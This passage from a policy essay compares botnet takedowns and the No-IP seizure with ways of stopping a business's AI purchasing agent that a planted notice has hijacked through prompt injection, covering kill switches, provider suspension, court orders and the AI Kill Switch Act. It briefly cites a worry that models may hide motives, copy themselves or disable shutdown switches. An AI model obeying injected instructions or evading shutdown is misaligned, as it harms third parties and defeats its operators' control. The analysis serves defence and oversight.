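| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | The FBI passed addresses to response teams and companies; a public website offered help | From the public announcement |
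| Exchange, 2021 | Email from the FBI, or through a provider | After deletion; the FBI had asked for a delay of up to 30 days |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police recorded addresses for later notices; a Dutch police website let people check their email addresses | After the first machines received the police file |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | Notices through internet providers; announcements on official websites | After the last warrant expired, over four months after the first deletions could begin |

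When officers search a computer remotely, American law normally requires them to make reasonable efforts to give its owner a copy of the warrant. A judge can allow a delay if, for example, telling people at once might lead someone to destroy evidence. In the Exchange and PlugX cases, the FBI argued that early publicity would let the hackers change their malware before agents could remove it.

That is a good reason for a short delay, but it is less convincing for an owner whose machine the FBI cleaned in September 2024 and who heard nothing until January. Until then, the owner didn't know that a foreign government's hackers might have taken files, and had no reason to change passwords or check the USB stick. The form of the notice was also weak. Email alone achieved little in the Mirai trial, and Exchange owners who missed the FBI's message could still be running a server with the original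 flaw.

### The No-IP seizure

The worst recorded harm to bystanders came from an operation involving the No-IP service, even though the operation altered nothing on anyone's machine. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose internet address keeps changing. Most customers use it to reach their own devices, but the operators of the Bladabindi and Jenxcus malware used it to keep track of infected computers.

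On 30 June 2014 Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains under an order that a federal court in Nevada had issued without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to answer every request for a name under those domains itself, blocking the malicious ones and passing on the rest. The digital rights group EFF counted just over 18,000 malicious names among nearly five million, or about 0.4%. Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic, so the legitimate names stopped working too.

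No-IP (2014) said that 1.8 million customers lost service. One was a student whose newly published game stopped working and got bad reviews. Another could no longer check on his elderly father through a security camera. Microsoft returned the seized domains after two days. Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* (2014) reports that Microsoft accepted in the settlement that the company behind No-IP was "not knowingly involved". Microsoft's list of its cases does not mention the outage.

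No-IP might have prevented most of this if the court had heard from it, since it could have blocked the 18,000 names without blocking the others. Microsoft argued that advance notice would let the malware's operators escape to another service. EFF replied that this was a reason to keep the suit secret from the operators but not from No-IP. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security (2014) that No-IP had always been responsive to researchers and the police.

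Microsoft had also accused No-IP of negligence, partly because it did not require users' real names and did not publish them. EFF warned that nearly every free service on the internet would be negligent under this standard. Microsoft and No-IP settled, so no court decided the point.

### How long the effects lasted

In its case against Kelihos, the Justice Department (2017) told the court that its earlier actions against Coreflood, GameOver Zeus and Dridex had each "successfully crippled the botnet". That was true of Coreflood, but Dridex was spreading again within weeks of the 2015 action. A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared in July 2014, about six weeks after the takedown. Stone-Gross had predicted this in eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, saying that nothing stopped the criminals from building another botnet from scratch. Microsoft had been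 filing lawsuits against Kelihos itself since 2011.

Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after police from several countries took it down. Its operators had to infect new machines because the old ones no longer contacted them. A takedown can permanently free one set of victims without ending the business that infected them.

In March 2026, American investigators seized domains and servers used by four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts more than three million infected devices, mostly products such as video recorders, webcams and routers. The botnets flooded targets with traffic, in some attacks at about 30 terabits per second. The announcement describes cutting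 off the controllers but does not mention cleaning the devices or notifying their owners.

The devices therefore probably remained easy to infect again. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that other botnets had already copied KimWolf's way of reaching devices inside home networks and were competing for the same ones. Arresting the prime suspects, a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old in Germany, might stop them but would not secure the devices.

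Microsoft's June 2026 action targeted Amadey, which gives criminals access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords from them. Different people wrote the two programs, but both relied on the same servers. Microsoft treated them as one conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime, so that one case could cover people involved in either. According to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI*, the company disrupted more than 200 command servers, cut criminals off from over 18,000 victims' computers, and was working with telecommunications companies to help the owners. Amadey and StealC had been linked to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, so the action may have missed many victims, although the two figures may not be comparable.

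Nearly all of these results come from the agencies and companies that ran the takedowns. They are better evidence of how many machines the criminals lost than of how much crime the takedowns prevented, because criminals can rent another botnet.

### Privacy and due process

No-IP could complain because it was a company that lost its business overnight, but the defendants in these suits are mostly criminals in hiding who don't appear in court. Nobody appeared for the defendants in the early stages of the Coreflood case, and the Justice Department later cited that case and GameOver Zeus as precedents when it asked for orders against Dridex and Kelihos. Later orders therefore rest largely on earlier ones that nobody had contested. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the police may delete malware from an innocent person's computer without their consent.

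EFF raised a narrower objection to the No-IP order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a restraining order binds the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them. The companies that manage domain names are none of these. Microsoft has answered this objection in other cases by relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions.

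Another objection concerns the warrants, which under the Fourth Amendment must describe the particular place the police will search. The Exchange warrant listed the location of every web shell, but the PlugX warrant covered any American computer whose malware contacted a certain address, and the FBI could not say in advance whose computers these were. Before the 2016 rule change, Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups had warned that it would let one judge approve the hacking of thousands of innocent people's machines. The Justice Department replied that the change affected only which judge could issue a warrant and did not permit any new kind of search. That reading of the rule is correct, but operations on this scale had been impractical when each district needed its own warrant.

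The government's answer on privacy is stronger. The warrants did not allow agents to read owners' documents or messages. In the Coreflood case, the FBI couldn't count the infected machines exactly because it chose not to collect the content needed to tell them apart. The government's answer on safety relies on testing. No owner appears to have reported damage from the Exchange or PlugX deletions, but an owner who didn't know about a deletion would have had trouble connecting a failure to it.

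Officials could also argue that a hidden back door threatens other people as well as the owner, and that asking for consent takes too long. The Exchange case is their best example, because the owners had already had a month of public warnings and a free patch. The Coreflood case is evidence that asking can work. The FBI planned to remove that malware only from the computers of organisations that had agreed in writing, and it still cleaned 19,000, more than four times as many as it reported for PlugX. But many of those computers belonged to hospitals, universities and companies that the FBI could find and telephone, and asking each household would have been much slower.

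## Who may stop or clean another firm's agent

The FBI had to send commands to other people's infected computers to clean them. A's agent is easier to stop from outside because it depends on other companies. A model provider answers its requests, a cloud host runs its program, and suppliers accept its messages. Any of them can stop part of what it does without entering A's systems.

### Where an outsider can stop an agent

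The table runs from the least intrusive step to the most intrusive. The times are rough estimates and start when somebody decides to act.

| Point of intervention | Who holds the switch | Under what right | How fast | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway of a firm the agent contacts | That firm | Its freedom to refuse messages and orders, unless a contract limits it | Minutes | A's lawful dealings with that firm |
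| Marketplace listing | The marketplace | Its membership terms | Minutes to hours | All of A's trade there |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them, such as A's bank or software supplier | Contract or court order | Minutes, though an open session may last longer | Anything else at A that uses the same login |
| Access to the model | The model provider | Terms of service or court order | Minutes | Possibly every agent on A's account |
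| Host | The cloud host | Contract or court order | Minutes | Every program on the machine |
| The agent's memory | A, or a company that stores the notes for A | A's consent, or probably a court order or warrant without it | Hours or days, because somebody has to find the text | Genuine notes that the edit removes by mistake |

These steps can't undo what the agent has already done. Cutting off computing power may stop the model's next response without halting actions already under way, as the trade publication A-Team Insight points out. The orders to C would probably have gone out before any outsider had reason to act. But the agent wrote to the forty suppliers a week later, so stopping it during that week would have protected them all.

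Some tools can stop part of an agent's work and leave the rest running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Such a tool could stop one suspicious order and let the rest of A's purchasing that day continue.

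Editing the agent's memory is the most intrusive step because its notes are A's business records, which may include past prices, delivery promises and how far A will go in a negotiation. The FBI could test its deletion command on its own copy of the malware, but every agent's notes are different, and A's agent may have paraphrased the notice and mixed it with genuine information. Deleting the notice could also destroy A's best evidence against B. It would be safer to copy the whole memory, then move the suspect passage to a place the agent can't read, so that A can restore it if the cleaner made a mistake.

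### The operator's own switch

The firm that runs an agent should be able to stop it fastest. In interim advice published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said operators should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner adds, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, that besides stopping the agent's program, the operator may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

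The advice is not binding and gives outsiders no power over A's agent. But it would help them indirectly, because the NCSC also wants agents to be easy to attribute, for example through identifying information in their messages. A supplier that received the notice would know whom to call, and A would have a switch ready.

Somebody still has to notice that something is wrong. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, writes that nobody was watching in three incidents when agents under test hacked outside systems. A hijacked purchasing agent would be less conspicuous than those break-ins. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its own agents. When a monitor raises an alarm, Axios reports, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a provider applied that rule to its customers' agents, A's agent would be paused whenever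 the provider's staff were too busy to check an alarm, even a false one.

### Suspension by a provider

A provider generally needs no court order to suspend A, because A agreed to its terms. For example, Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long let it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party. If the suspension was a mistake, the provider can restore service within hours. It could also slow the agent down instead of suspending it, as Chocron and colleagues mention. A court or government agency is unlikely to act as quickly or flexibly on a single purchasing agent.

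But the provider would have an interest in the dispute it was judging. If it also made the model, it might suspend A to limit its own liability, or leave the agent running to avoid drawing attention to a weakness in its product. Providers' terms often exclude liability for losses caused by a suspension, and A may have no independent body to appeal to. Moving to another provider could take weeks if A built its purchasing around one model.

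### Court orders and the Storm-2139 case

Microsoft has already used the courts against people who abused other companies' access to AI. In summer 2024 it discovered that outsiders were using stolen keys to run its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Some keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, found customers' credentials in public sources and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

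Microsoft revoked the stolen access itself, teiss reports, but it needed a court to act against the parts of the operation it didn't control. On 19 December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, under laws on hacking, copyright, trademarks and organised crime. The court let Microsoft gather evidence early, seize a website the group relied on and redirect the site's traffic to Microsoft's own server. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

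In this case the group ran the models itself, using other firms' accounts, and did not hijack another firm's agent. The firms that owned the accounts were still in a position somewhat like A's, because cancelling a stolen key also stops the owner's legitimate work until the owner installs a new one.

A court can give orders to companies that have no contract with the victim, such as the registry that manages a website's address, and a judge has to examine the evidence first. However, Microsoft sued about five months after discovering the abuse. A judge can sign an urgent order within a day, but C's lawyers would first have to work out what had happened, and by then C would have cut the steel.

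Courts also often issue urgent orders without hearing the other side, as happened to No-IP's customers. Federal rules limit the damage somewhat. A restraining order issued this way normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. A might not be able to do that if the order named only an unknown attacker and A's model provider.

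### An emergency power for an agency

An infection that spread among customers of several model providers would be the best reason to give an agency emergency powers. Each provider would see only its own customers. An agency could send every provider the text of the notice and order them to pause the affected agents, without suing each one separately.

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single account, cut off users or shut down a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", provided the response was proportionate. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

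The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill probably covers the providers of the most widely used models, but it excludes volunteers who publish a free agent program.

One kind of covered incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, so C's $900,000 loss is far too small. Another kind, a "loss-of-control scenario", has no minimum loss and occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A never intended to order fittings from C, so a small hijack could qualify on a literal reading. But a court might read the definition more narrowly, because the bill's examples concern matters such as critical infrastructure and agents that alter their own safety restrictions.

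Lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for a bill requiring shutdown controls, but the bill might not cover such an attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

The bill gives A very little protection against a mistaken order. The AI company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. A could use neither route because it is the company's customer. The company would have to notify A "to the extent practicable", and the bill provides no compensation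 for anyone.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that shutting down a whole model would also stop many businesses that had nothing to do with the incident. To limit this disruption, the bill would have the department consider milder measures, including slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving work to an earlier version. Temporarily preventing agents from saving new notes, for example, might slow an infection while letting most purchasing continue.

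Bill Gates argues that the debate over an AI kill switch is premature because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Semafor reports the opposite worry, that capable models may hide their motives, copy themselves or disable the switch. For a hijacked purchasing agent, Gates's point about monitoring is more useful, because Firm A could switch its agent off in seconds if it knew about the notice.

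In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in the new Congress. Two related proposals had not become law either:

- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a shutdown mechanism. In September the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up its consideration, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.
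- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for detecting prompt injection and revoking an agent's access at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*. The standards would guide organisations in controlling agents on their own systems, which would help a supplier block A's agent but not shut it down.

If a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the European Union's AI Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict the system. The European Commission can require similar steps from makers of general-purpose models. These powers suit a dangerous product better than one hijacked copy of a product, and C's financial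 loss would rarely count as a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, may be more useful if it covers A, because it lets authorities order a firm to fix its security failings.

### Self-help by the victim

Suppose a supplier finds the notice in A's email, and nobody at A answers the phone. The supplier can block A's messages at its own gateway without asking anyone. It might also be tempted to tell A's agent to delete the notice and stop sending it. That would be fast, and the supplier may be the only firm that knows about the infection.

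Older law allows some emergency use of other people's property. In Ploof v. Putnam (1908), Vermont's supreme court held that a family caught in a storm could tie their boat to a stranger's dock. In Vincent v. Lake Erie (1910), Minnesota's supreme court held that a shipowner was right to keep its ship at a dock during a storm but had to pay for the damage the ship did to the dock. By analogy, a supplier could clean A's agent in an emergency if it paid for anything it broke.

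A message sent to clean another firm's agent would itself be a prompt injection, and laws against hacking would probably forbid it. Changing those laws to allow it would be risky, because a victim can misidentify the source or do more harm than the infection. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch. Its traffic clogged networks, including one that the US Navy and Marine Corps used. Agents that obeyed strangers' cleaning instructions would also be easier to hijack.

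Members of Congress proposed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. It would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's computer in some circumstances. Victims could also have entered an innocent intermediary's computer, which is the closest thing to A's agent, but only to do what was needed to trace the attack.

### What a fair rule might require

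How much evidence an outsider should need depends on what the stop would cost A. Suppose that doing the agent's work by hand costs A $20,000 a day, and that a hijacked agent would cause others an average of $200,000 a day in harm. Suspending the agent is worthwhile if

chance of a hijack > cost of stopping ÷ harm prevented = $20,000 ÷ $200,000 = 10%

Having a person at A approve each outgoing order and message might cost only $2,000 a day. If that prevented 95% of the harm, it would be worthwhile once the chance of a hijack reached about 1%. Even if the provider were certain of the hijack, suspending the agent instead would prevent only another $10,000 of harm a day and cost A another $18,000. So a provider should normally start by requiring approval, and suspend the agent if nobody at A responds or if the agent can act without approval.

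These figures are invented, but the same reasoning helps with real evidence. If the exact text of a known notice appears in A's saved notes, the provider has a strong case for acting. An unsupported complaint from one of A's competitors might justify requiring approval for a few hours while the provider checks it.

A should get a telephone call as soon as the restriction begins, since it is not hiding and its provider already has its number. In botnet cases, by contrast, the applicant often has to keep its plans secret and doesn't know who the defendants are. In its case against Amadey and StealC, for example, Microsoft published a notice warning unknown defendants that the court might rule against them if they didn't respond.

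A provider might be allowed, on its own authority, to require approval for the agent's actions for three days and to suspend the agent fully for one day. Anything longer would need a decision by someone independent of the provider who has heard from A. Editing the agent's memory would need A's consent or a court order. An appeal must be quick to be useful, because waiting the five days set in the Kill Switch Act would cost A $100,000 under a full suspension.

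Compensation should depend on whether the agent was really hijacked. If it was, A should bear the cost of the stop and try to recover it from B, because the stop protected others from A's agent. If it wasn't, and A did nothing to arouse suspicion, A has lost money to protect strangers and has a good claim to be repaid. German police law applies roughly this principle to people the police mistake for the source of a danger. American courts are less generous. In Lech v. Jackson (2019), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a family whose house the police had wrecked while pursuing a suspect hiding there.

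A company seeking an injunction in an American federal court normally has to provide security for the losses of anyone the court wrongly restrains. The security covers only parties to the case, so it might not cover A. English courts can also ask the applicant to promise to compensate outsiders, which would be a better model.

Providers could afford to compensate customers for small mistakes. In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 agents, paying for every wrongful stop would cost $1 million, or $10 per agent. Paying would also give the provider a reason to improve its detector. But if it paid for wrongful stops and never for ignoring a well-supported warning, it would have a reason to leave hijacked agents running. A fair rule would therefore make the provider pay for both mistakes.

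### When A is abroad or runs its own model

If A is in another country but rents its model from an American provider, the provider can suspend A as easily as it could suspend a domestic customer. American courts may also be able to act through other suppliers. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over foreign defendants partly because they had used American hosting companies and web addresses managed by companies in Virginia.

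This reach is useful against criminals but harder to justify against a legitimate foreign firm, which would have to hire American lawyers to get its purchasing agent back. Other governments could use the same argument to stop American firms' agents through suppliers in their own countries. A foreign firm should at least be able to appeal remotely, on the same terms as a domestic one.

If A runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, no model provider can suspend it and no cloud host can isolate it. The Kill Switch Act would not help much, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Disabling such a chip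 would also stop everything else A ran on it, and a plumber's ordinary laptop might not contain one.

Outsiders would then have to act through the businesses A deals with. Its bank could hold payments, a marketplace could suspend its account, and its internet provider could quarantine it. Suppliers could refuse messages from its agent until a person at A confirmed that the agent was clean. The police would probably need a warrant to enter A's machine and remove the notice without A's consent, much as the FBI needed warrants to act against botnets. If A were abroad, they would usually also need help from that country's authorities.
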